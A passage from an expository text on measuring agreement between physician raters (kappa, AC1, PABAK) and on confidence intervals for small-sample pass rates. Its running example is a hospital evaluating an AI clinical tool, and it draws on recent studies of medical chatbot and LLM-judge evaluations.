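Critics of kappa say it penalizes raters for a mix of cases they did not choose. De Vet and colleagues built an example to resemble a real study, in which rheumatologists judged from pairs of X-rays whether joint damage had progressed in 46 patients. The two readers agree on 38 of 46 patients (83%) whether or not they know which X-ray came first. But kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they do not, because knowing the order leads them to report progression in 80% of patients instead of 37%.

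Like the ICC, kappa relates the raters' errors to how much the cases differ. De Vet and colleagues illustrate this with a weighing scale. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for telling adults apart, but it makes the scale nearly useless for telling newborns apart. A doctor who only wants to know whether a colleague would give the same answer needs a measure of the error itself.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) go further in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, advising researchers that AC1 might always be appropriate. Gwet's support for AC1 comes partly from a simulation in which 95% of subjects had a trait and both raters flipped a coin 5% of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% too low on average, while AC1 was within 1% of the true value.

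Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that Gwet's "true value" comes from the same coin-flip model as AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closer to it. They also point out that 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate p would *disagree*. In the hospital's table, Cohen's chance agreement is 0.804 and Gwet's is 0.196, which add up to 1. AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even though raters become more likely to match by chance.

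In Vach and Gerke's most striking example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive but never rate the same case negative. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest possible with those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

We can run similar tests on the hospital's table. The last two columns below show two earlier cases, one in which B hurries and accepts everything without reading, and one in which A's 5 rejections and B's 6 never overlap.

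| | Hospital's tool | Worse tool | B accepts everything | No shared rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.12 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Agreement on "acceptable" | 94% | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| Agreement on "unacceptable" | 55% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

AC1 goes up slightly when B stops reading, which is a serious defect in a safety evaluation. The defect comes from AC1's assumption that an unsure rater flips a coin. A tired physician who is unsure about an output will probably pass it more than half the time, because that is easier than rejecting it, and two physicians with this habit will often agree without having judged anything. The B-statistic, which Bangdiwala invented and which Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer to the other measures they compared, also rises, from 0.88 to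 0.90. PABAK does not change. Only kappa and agreement on "unacceptable" show the problem.

Real examples used to support AC1 can have the same problem. Zec and colleagues asked three evaluators whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials. Kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881, and Zec and colleagues considered AC1 more plausible. But one evaluator never answered "community", and the other two gave that answer 4 and 6 times. The published counts imply that those two gave it for the same trial only once. On another question, about trial design, AC1 was 0.781 and kappa was 0.230. Zec and colleagues write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs, which is what a low kappa would lead a reader to suspect.

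Still, the critics of kappa have a good argument too. Suppose that two physicians each judge 95% of outputs correctly, good or bad, and make their errors independently. The only thing that changes is how many outputs are bad:

| Outputs that are truly unacceptable | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% |
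| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 30% |

The physicians are equally skilled in every row, but their rejections become less trustworthy as bad outputs become rarer. When only 2% of outputs are bad, most of a physician's rejections are false alarms, because a few mistakes among the many good outputs outnumber the bad outputs the physician catches. Kappa falls for this reason, while AC1 rises. A kappa of 0.25 is therefore a reasonable measure of how well these ratings separate good from bad outputs in this set, but a poor measure of the physicians' general ability.

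A low kappa can mean, as its defenders also say, that the sample barely tested whether raters can recognize failures, but weak raters can produce the same value on a set with plenty of failures. The confidence interval is more informative. The large-sample formula gives the hospital's kappa of 0.49 a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.87. Kappa would have been 0.34 if A had accepted one of the 3 outputs that both rejected, and 0.62 if B had rejected one of the outputs that only A rejected. For the worse tool, which had 23 shared rejections, the interval is narrower, at 0.63 to 0.97.

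AC1 has a narrower interval on the hospital's data, from 0.76 to 0.99. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues that favor AC1 for this kind of stability when samples are small and one verdict dominates. But the stability is less useful here because the 42 outputs that both physicians accepted largely determine the result. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites Vach and Gerke's point that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model of chance rather than producing a better estimate of the same quantity.

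Researchers who switch from kappa to AC1 often keep the labels used for kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that locate events in videos, uses AC1 because most of its quality-control verdicts were "acceptable". For surgical videos, two annotators agreed on 83% of verdicts and AC1 was 0.782, the low end of a range that the paper calls "substantial to near-perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Those two figures imply a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.3, which would be "fair" on the same scale. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply these labels to AC1, and they call the campaign to replace kappa with AC1 an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

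A kappa of exactly 0 also needs careful interpretation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for some tasks in which one annotator gave every item the same label, and attributes the low values to the prevalence paradox. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, includes pairs of raters with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 between 0.86 and 0.89. When one rater uses only one label, the data cannot show whether that rater would recognize the other category. An AC1 of 0.89 can then make it seem that the raters have been shown to distinguish the two categories when they have not, but a kappa of 0 does not prove that they are unable to.

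The remedy is to include more failures. A university teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, advises researchers to balance positive and negative cases when they plan an agreement study. A hospital cannot know in advance which outputs will be bad, but it can mix in, say, 20 outputs with planted errors and leave these outputs out of the tool's score. The resulting kappa would describe the enriched set, so the hospital should report it separately from the kappa for the original 50.

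### Three recent studies

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 22 patient questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery to five chatbots. Two vascular surgeons independently scored the 110 responses from 0 to 2 for agreement with clinical guidelines, and used another three-level scale to flag potential risks. On each scale, they gave the same score to 98.2% of responses. Weighted kappa was 0.491, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 1.000.

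These figures are consistent with both surgeons giving full marks to 107 responses, both marking down the same one, and each marking down one other that the other surgeon did not. Kappa would then depend almost entirely on the one response they both marked down. If one surgeon had given it full marks, kappa would have been about −0.01, although they would still have agreed on 97% of responses.

The same table would also explain the very wide interval. Zhong and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew 110 pairs of scores at random from the original 110, with repeats allowed, and recalculated kappa each time. About 37% of these draws would omit the one response that both surgeons marked down. Other draws would keep that response but omit both disputes, giving a kappa of 1.

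An anesthesiologist also scored 25 of the responses and matched the final adjudicated scores on 24. This 96.0% agreement was slightly lower than the agreement between the surgeons, but kappa was higher, at 0.648, with an interval from 0 to 1. Neither kappa is good evidence about whether doctors can identify risky advice. Zhong and colleagues sensibly printed exact agreement beside kappa and warned that so many top scores rule out conclusions about safety. The same table would give an AC1 of about 0.98, which could easily have encouraged readers to draw such a conclusion.

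In their myeloma-record study, Moll and colleagues tested their AI systems on a second group of 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records. On 40 simple lookup questions about these patients, two oncologists agreed 75.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. Moll and colleagues say kappa was low because 72.5% of the answers were "False", which raises chance agreement, but this explains less of the low kappa than it first seems to.

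That is true but incomplete. In the main group of patients, the oncologists agreed on 74.6% of the questions about events over time, and kappa was 0.60. But 75% is not high agreement for simple lookup questions. Even with equal numbers of "True" and "False" answers, it would give a kappa of only 0.50. The 10 disagreements in 40 questions account for the drop from a perfect kappa of 1 to 0.50, and the lopsided answers account for the further drop to 0.34.

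Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers. On the hardest questions in the main group, such as whether a patient was eligible for a therapy, the oncologists agreed only 61.4% of the time but had a kappa of 0.57. The published figures imply chance agreement of roughly 10% on those questions, compared with 62% on the MIMIC-IV lookup questions. A reader who compared only the kappas would conclude that the oncologists were better at judging eligibility than at looking up a simple fact.

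Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, report several measures side by side. Ten physicians independently judged whether five language models had answered 200 German medical questions correctly, with a reference answer in view. (The study also tested AI raters.) For each model's answers, the researchers calculated kappa for all 45 possible pairs of physicians and averaged the results. Three of the models show how the measures can differ:

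| Model that wrote the answers | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.1% | 0.618 | 0.783 | 0.599 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9% | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.4% | 0.587 | 0.609 | 0.578 |

The physicians agreed most often about Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of these models from Google, but their kappa was higher for the larger model in the same family. The panel judged only 13.6% of Gemma 3 4B's answers correct, so two physicians could agree often just by marking nearly every answer incorrect.

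Observed agreement differs fairly clearly between the two Gemma models, with intervals of 86.3% to 91.7% and 79.9% to 85.7%. The kappa intervals, 0.514 to 0.711 and 0.595 to 0.713, overlap almost completely, so they don't show a clear difference. The safest interpretation is that the physicians distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well for both models, and that Gemma 3 4B gave them more answers that were easy to reject.

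All these figures exclude pairs in which either physician abstained. This probably makes them somewhat too high, because physicians abstained more often on questions they considered hard. Physicians agreed much less about which questions were hard, with an alpha of 0.208.

### What to report

The evaluators should report the full table first, because a reader can calculate every measure in this section from its four numbers. They should then report agreement on each verdict and the counts used to calculate it. For the hospital, agreement is 94% on "acceptable" and 55% on "unacceptable", but the 55% is based on only 11 rejections of 8 different outputs.

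One chance-corrected measure is enough, as long as the evaluators choose it before they see the ratings and report its interval. Kappa is the better choice for a safety evaluation, because it drops to 0 when a rater accepts everything. Evaluators who prefer AC1 should name it clearly and not compare it with other studies' kappas. The hospital could write: "The physicians agreed on 45 of 50 outputs, accepting 42 and rejecting 3 (kappa 0.49, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.87)." It should not call this agreement "moderate", since the interval runs from "slight" to "almost perfect".

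## Why physicians disagree and what that does to accuracy figures

The hospital's kappa would be 0.49 whether physician B has higher standards than physician A or was tired that afternoon, but the two causes have different remedies and affect the tool's score differently.

### Five reasons for a split verdict

Some raters are stricter than others. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. The gap was widest, at 1.69 points, on a scale for how clearly a response stated the chatbot's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on that scale, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient one scored 4.

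A steady gap like this is easy to find by comparing averages, but a vague criterion may be a second cause. In an interview, the strictest psychiatrist said that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. They had trained together for 90 minutes with the same written scale, but the scale allowed both standards.

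In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou, 2026), ten rheumatologists scored four chatbots' answers to 54 questions about pregnancy and rheumatic disease. Most average scores were above 4 out of 5, yet Fleiss' kappa ranged only from −0.04 to 0.06. Kappa was low partly because it was unweighted, so on the five-point scale a 4 and a 5 counted as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) are higher, at 0.26 to 0.69, but they match the formula for the reliability of all ten raters' average score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rheumatologist's scores would have a reliability of only about 0.03 to 0.18.

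Rewriting a vague criterion does not always help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI judges, language models that score other systems' outputs. An editing model rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most often. For news summaries, agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their scores came no closer to those of human experts. For medical conversations, even agreement between the judges did not detectably improve. People may respond differently to a clearer rubric, but higher agreement alone does not prove that the new wording is better.

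Raters can also disagree because the case leaves something out. Suppose an output recommends ibuprofen for an 80-year-old with back pain, and the case does not mention kidney function. Rater A assumes healthy kidneys and accepts the output, while Rater B assumes impaired kidneys and rejects it. Both have reasoned correctly, but about different patients. One of the psychiatrists described the same problem to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

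In other cases, the facts are complete but there is no settled medical answer. Vossen and colleagues point out that European recommendations on rheumatic drugs in pregnancy sometimes conflict with the drugs' own labels, so two careful specialists can disagree and each cite an authority.

Finally, the same physician may judge the same output differently on another day. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to sort patients' home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. Each clinician later re-graded 20 readings they had already graded and chose the same level 75.8% of the time on average, with a range of 55% to 95%. Two clinicians agreed with each other 59.7% of the time. Clinicians therefore disagreed with their own earlier grades on about 24% of readings and with each other on about 40%, so individual inconsistency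 could account for roughly three-fifths of the disagreement between them. This is a rough estimate because each clinician re-graded only 20 readings.

Other tasks are more repeatable. When the three physicians in Kocaman and colleagues' study compared the same AI answers again after two weeks, they changed about 17% of their labels. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course for 751 pathologists, who estimated what share of tumor cells carried the protein PD-L1. On a second day, they put 95.9% of samples on the same side of a 1% cutoff as on the first, and 91.4% on the same side of a 50% cutoff. A numerical criterion and training on that exact task probably both make judgments more repeatable.

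### What HealthBench's physicians disagreed about

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing AI models. Each conversation has its own rubric, and 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped build the set, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese alternative, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 rubric criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that AI models generated most of the conversations.

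An AI model does the routine grading. To check it, OpenAI collected physicians' judgements on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes these 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician marked one criterion as met or not met by one AI response. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

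Borgohain and Mariathas first asked why some judgements were "met" and others "not met". They coded the two answers as 1 and 0, and fitted a model in which each judgement is the sum of four parts:

judgement = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

The model estimates how much each part varies. If some physicians said "met" far more often than others on comparable items, the leniency part would have a large variance. The estimates were:

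| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for a small share of the variance, but they may still matter in a small evaluation. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. With an overall average of about 76%, roughly two-thirds of physicians would mark between 69% and 82% of the same items as met. These differences mostly average out across 186 physicians, but a hospital that uses only two to judge its test cases could easily pick two lenient ones.

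The unexplained remainder includes both disagreement among physicians and differences between good and bad responses that every physician would recognize. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as noise in the physicians' judgements, because their model has no separate term for the quality of each response.

The published figures allow a rough split of the remainder. If a share q of physicians would mark an item as met, the variance among their judgements is q(1 − q), and two of them disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the variance is half the disagreement rate. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total. Differences in physicians' general leniency account for 2.4 of those 61 points. The remainder therefore consists of about 59 points of other disagreement and about 23 points of real differences between responses.

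Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so a criterion that responses often fail is not necessarily one that physicians dispute. Physicians disagreed slightly more often about criteria that called for a value judgement. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

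The clearest result concerns missing information. In a separate process, physicians had already labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 items:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

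The odds of a dispute are the disputed share divided by the undisputed share. They were 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 when context was missing or wording was ambiguous, and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 when there was no uncertainty. Before rounding, the ratio of these odds is 2.55, with a 95% interval of 2.13 to 3.06. The same ratio for real medical uncertainty compared with no uncertainty was 1.01, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.25. Real medical uncertainty may still have a modest effect, but one much smaller than that of missing context or ambiguous wording.

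Doctors do argue about unsettled questions, but the HealthBench physicians were judging responses rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response admitted the uncertainty. The criteria may also explain part of the missing-context result, since physicians disagreed on 30.0% of items about whether a response had sought more context, compared with 19.2% of items about hedging. Adding the missing facts to half the cases would show how much the facts themselves contribute to disagreement. Even taken at face value, these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so completing every case would leave most of it in place.

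### What two raters per item cannot show

Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of items. If they disagreed, their split does not show whether the profession is evenly divided or one of them holds an unusual view. Two physicians can also agree when the profession is divided. If 30% of all physicians would reject a response, two picked at random will still agree about it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

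The overall rate of 22.5% could therefore arise in very different ways. Every item might have about 13% of physicians dissenting, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is about 0.225. Or physicians might be evenly divided on 45% of items and unanimous on the rest, since two physicians would disagree on about half of the evenly divided items. A majority vote of many physicians would settle nearly all the disagreements in the first case but few in the second.

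No physician judged the same item twice, either. If a physician rejects a response that most colleagues would accept, the data cannot show whether that is a settled opinion or a lapse the physician would not repeat the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas call repeat ratings the most important next step. The hospital could collect them with little extra work by having A and B rate ten of the 50 outputs again a few weeks later.

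### Asking raters how sure they are

A confidence rating takes a few seconds and helps to locate the doubtful verdicts. In Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, five mental health clinicians read 125 journal entries that an AI model had written in the voices of fictitious patients. They rated each entry as showing no, low, moderate or high risk of suicidal thoughts, and then rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. Researchers grouped the entries by the clinicians' average confidence:

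| Average confidence | Entries | Fleiss' kappa | AI matched clinicians on whether to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | 42 | 0.12 | 83% |
| 7.5 to below 8.5 | 62 | 0.63 | 95% |
| 8.5 or higher | 21 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column compares the clinicians' consensus with the combined verdict of five OpenAI models. The overall match is 92%, but this figure hides a large difference. On the 42 doubtful entries, the clinicians' four-level ratings agreed only slightly more than chance, so a match or mismatch there is weak evidence of whether the AI was right.

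The mix of ratings may differ between the groups, so the three kappas are not perfectly comparable. The clinicians also had no set protocol, which probably increased disagreement on the harder entries. Still, a rise from 0.12 to perfect agreement is too large to dismiss and suggests that clinicians have some sense of which verdicts their colleagues would share.

### How a fallible verdict distorts a score

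Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are truly acceptable, and that the physicians' final verdict is wrong 10% of the time for good and bad outputs alike. The physicians would accept 81 of the 90 good outputs and 1 of the 10 bad ones, so the measured rate would be 82% instead of 90%. The 9 wrong rejections outnumber the 1 wrong acceptance because there are nine times as many good outputs to misjudge.

In general, let t be the share of outputs that are truly acceptable, s the share of good outputs that the verdict accepts (its sensitivity), and c the share of bad outputs that it rejects (its specificity). The measured rate m adds the good outputs that pass to the bad ones that slip through:

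m = ts + (1 − t)(1 − c)

Here the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The errors cancel only when the number of wrongly rejected outputs equals the number wrongly accepted, so that t(1 − s) = (1 − t)(1 − c). If the two error rates are equal, this happens only when half of the outputs are good. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, describes the same crossing point. The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

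If 90% of outputs are good and reviewers have a 10% chance of rejecting each good one, the errors would cancel only if reviewers also accepted 90% of the bad outputs. The accuracy score would then be right, but the reviewers would miss nearly all the dangerous advice.

Physicians' errors are probably not symmetrical. When the 20 primary care physicians reviewed faulty message drafts, most of them missed the error in every one. The last column below therefore assumes a lax verdict, which rejects only 1% of good outputs but accepts half of the bad ones:

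| Truly acceptable | Measured, 10% errors both ways | Measured, lax verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 74% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 82% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% |

If verdicts are wrong 10% of the time for acceptable and unacceptable answers alike, even a perfect tool scores 90%. Differences between tools also shrink, so a true difference between 80% and 90% appears as 8 points. The better tool still scores higher as long as verdicts are equally reliable for both. But if one tool writes so smoothly that its faults are hard to spot, it could be acceptable 80% of the time and score 89.2%, while a plainer tool that is acceptable 90% of the time scores 82%.

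Evaluators who know the error rates can solve the formula for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

t = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The hospital judged the tool correct in 45 of 50 cases, or 90%. If its verdicts reject 10% of correct answers and accept 10% of incorrect ones, the tool's true accuracy is (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 100%. If the verdicts are lax, accepting 99% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, the true accuracy is (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.49, or about 82%. The hospital's result is therefore consistent with both a flawless tool and one that fails nearly one patient in five, even before allowing for the small sample.

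To choose between these, the hospital would have to test its physicians on outputs whose quality it already knows. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, however, that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. If s and c are both 0.6, for example, a one-point change in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by five points. The test errors also have to resemble those in the real evaluation. If the hospital plants blatant mistakes, such as a tenfold overdose, its physicians will catch most of them, and it will overestimate how many subtle mistakes they catch.

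A similar problem arises when evaluators compare a tool's yes-or-no answers with a reference standard that contains errors. Suppose the tool and the reference are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, they match on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they are wrong on the same cases, they match on all of them, and if their errors never overlap, they match on only 80%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates such best and worst cases for diagnostic models. A tool that has learned the physicians' habits, including the bad ones, will score near the top of the range.

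Correcting the reference ratings afterward can introduce a new bias. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI system rated 17 readings at least two levels more urgent than the majority of three clinicians did. Two physicians reviewed these readings and, after discussion, did not uphold the majority's rating for any of them. The clinicians may have missed real problems, but the reviewers could also read the AI's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. The study had no such review for the 38 readings that the AI rated less urgent than the majority did, so the review could only make the AI look better.

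### One verdict or a spread

All of these formulas assume that each output is either acceptable or not. Jafari and colleagues argue that this is sometimes false for mental health advice. In their interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The average of their scores may match a view that none of them holds. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues think adjudication would force an expert to give up a defensible clinical philosophy and would produce a false consensus. Reporting the spread of scores would at least show the hospital that a competent psychiatrist considers the advice dangerous.

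Clinicians can agree closely overall and still disagree sharply on individual cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes six clinicians who used a structured rubric, met regularly to check their ratings and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Yet their most common disagreement, 63 of the 229 recorded, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single verdict on each of those conversations would hide the disagreement, which is what readers most need to know about.

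The case for a single verdict is that many disagreements are just mistakes, and reporting a spread makes them look like legitimate differences of opinion. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* had five clinicians rate AI answers. The reliability of one clinician's scores was 0.11, while that of the average of all five was 0.38. Averaging raised reliability even for the three psychiatrists, from 0.27 to 0.53. In the myeloma study, few of the settled disputes could have changed a patient's treatment. A hospital also has to decide whether to use the tool, and if it receives only a spread, someone with less expertise will have to choose between the experts.

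The better choice depends on why the raters disagree. If one physician overlooked a drug allergy, the hospital should correct the verdict. If the case left out kidney function, the hospital should add the result and have both physicians rate the output again. It should report a spread when the physicians have the same facts and read the criterion the same way but still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

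Some disputes that look philosophical also involve a factual question. The psychiatrists would surely have agreed on whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI. The hospital can decide whether to require that reminder before anyone starts rating. The psychiatrists' widest gap is therefore weaker evidence of irreconcilable philosophies than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Their case is stronger for the suicide responses, because rewording the rubric cannot settle how cautious a chatbot should be.

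The hospital can publish the adjudicated total of 45 and, for each of its own 5 disputed outputs, add one line giving each physician's reason. Readers could then see whether the physicians disagreed about wording or about a dose.

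## What a few dozen cases can and cannot show

The physicians accepted 45 of the hospital's 50 outputs, or 90%. Even if every verdict is sound and the hospital drew its cases at random, the tool's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, because of chance in which cases were drawn.

### The interval around 45 out of 50

Those limits come from a method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's idea was to go through every possible true pass rate and keep the ones that fit the result. If the true rate is p, the scores of repeated 50-case studies scatter around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. A rate p therefore stays in the interval if

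|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50)

To find the two limits, replace "≤" with "=" and square both sides. Since 1.96² is 3.84, this gives

53.84p² − 93.84p + 40.5 = 0

The solutions are p = 0.786 and p = 0.957. For x acceptable outputs in n cases, and z = 1.96, the same steps give

limits = [x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The textbook (Wald) interval uses the observed 0.90 instead of p to calculate the standard error. This simplifies the arithmetic to 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/50), which gives 81.7% to 98.3%. The interval is about as wide as Wilson's but sits roughly 3 points higher, and exact probabilities show that this is too high. It includes 98%, although a tool with that true rate would score 45 or lower only about 0.3% of the time, and it excludes 80%, although a tool with that true rate would score 45 or higher about 5% of the time.

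The error matters most when a tool scores well by chance. A tool with a true rate of 90% will get 48 or more of 50 cases right about 11% of the time. With so few failures, the textbook formula gives a small standard error and a narrow interval that lies entirely above 90%. Over many 50-case studies of this tool, the textbook "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 88% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson's. After a perfect score, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%.

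Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that larger samples do not reliably solve the problem. With 100 cases, the textbook interval contains a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of studies, but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. With a true rate of 0.5%, this share, called coverage, is 94.5% at 591 cases and 79.2% at 592. Coverage jumps because failures come in whole numbers, so a tiny change in the rate or the sample size can make the interval for one common count miss the true rate. Many textbooks allow the formula when a sample has at least 5 successes and 5 failures, a check the hospital would pass with exactly 5 failures.

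Evaluators of AI systems have often used the same formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve, which justifies the formula.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 sets of test results for each accuracy at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, the kind Zhong and colleagues used, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

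Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the results and reports the middle 95%. For the hospital, the main methods give these limits:

| Method | 95% interval for 45 of 50 |
|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 81.7% to 98.3% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 78.6% to 95.6% |
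| Agresti–Coull (add 2 successes and 2 failures, then use the textbook formula) | 78.1% to 96.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 78.2% to 96.7% |

The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage, so its intervals are usually wider than necessary. The choice among the last four methods makes little difference here. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson's interval for a single pass rate after simulating studies with fewer than 100 cases. The resulting free software, evalstats, does not report statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

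A hospital that requires a pass rate of at least 90% can't tell from 45 passes in 50 cases whether the tool qualifies. Even 49 out of 50 gives a Wilson interval of 89.5% to 99.7%, so only a perfect score would rule out a rate below 90%. With only 30 cases, even a perfect score is not enough. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models respond to one invented scenario, ran each model 30 times in each setting and gives a lower limit of 88.6% for behavior that appeared in all 30 runs.

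Adding cases narrows the interval slowly, and halving its width takes about four times as many cases. If the hospital again found 90% acceptable, the interval would be 85.1% to 93.4% with 200 cases and 87.1% to 92.3% with 500.

### When no severe error appears

Suppose that none of the 50 outputs contained a severe error, such as a fatal dose. If the tool makes severe errors in a share h of cases, the chance of seeing none in 50 is (1 − h)^50. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper limit:

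(1 − h)^50 = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

A simpler version works for any reasonably large number of cases. Taking logarithms of (1 − h)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − h) = −3.00. For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so h is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 cases. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized in 1983.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They took published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit for the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on a single series like these.

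The 5.8% limit is the highest severe-error rate that fits a clean result by this standard. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, and the hospital's tool might never make a severe error. The 5% cutoff is also optional. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any confidence level, and the hospital's limit would be 4.5% at 90% confidence and 8.8% at 99%.

The next table shows how often a dangerous tool would produce a clean result:

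| True rate of severe errors | No severe error in 50 cases | In 300 cases | In 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | almost never | almost never |
| 5% | 7.7% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 5.0% |

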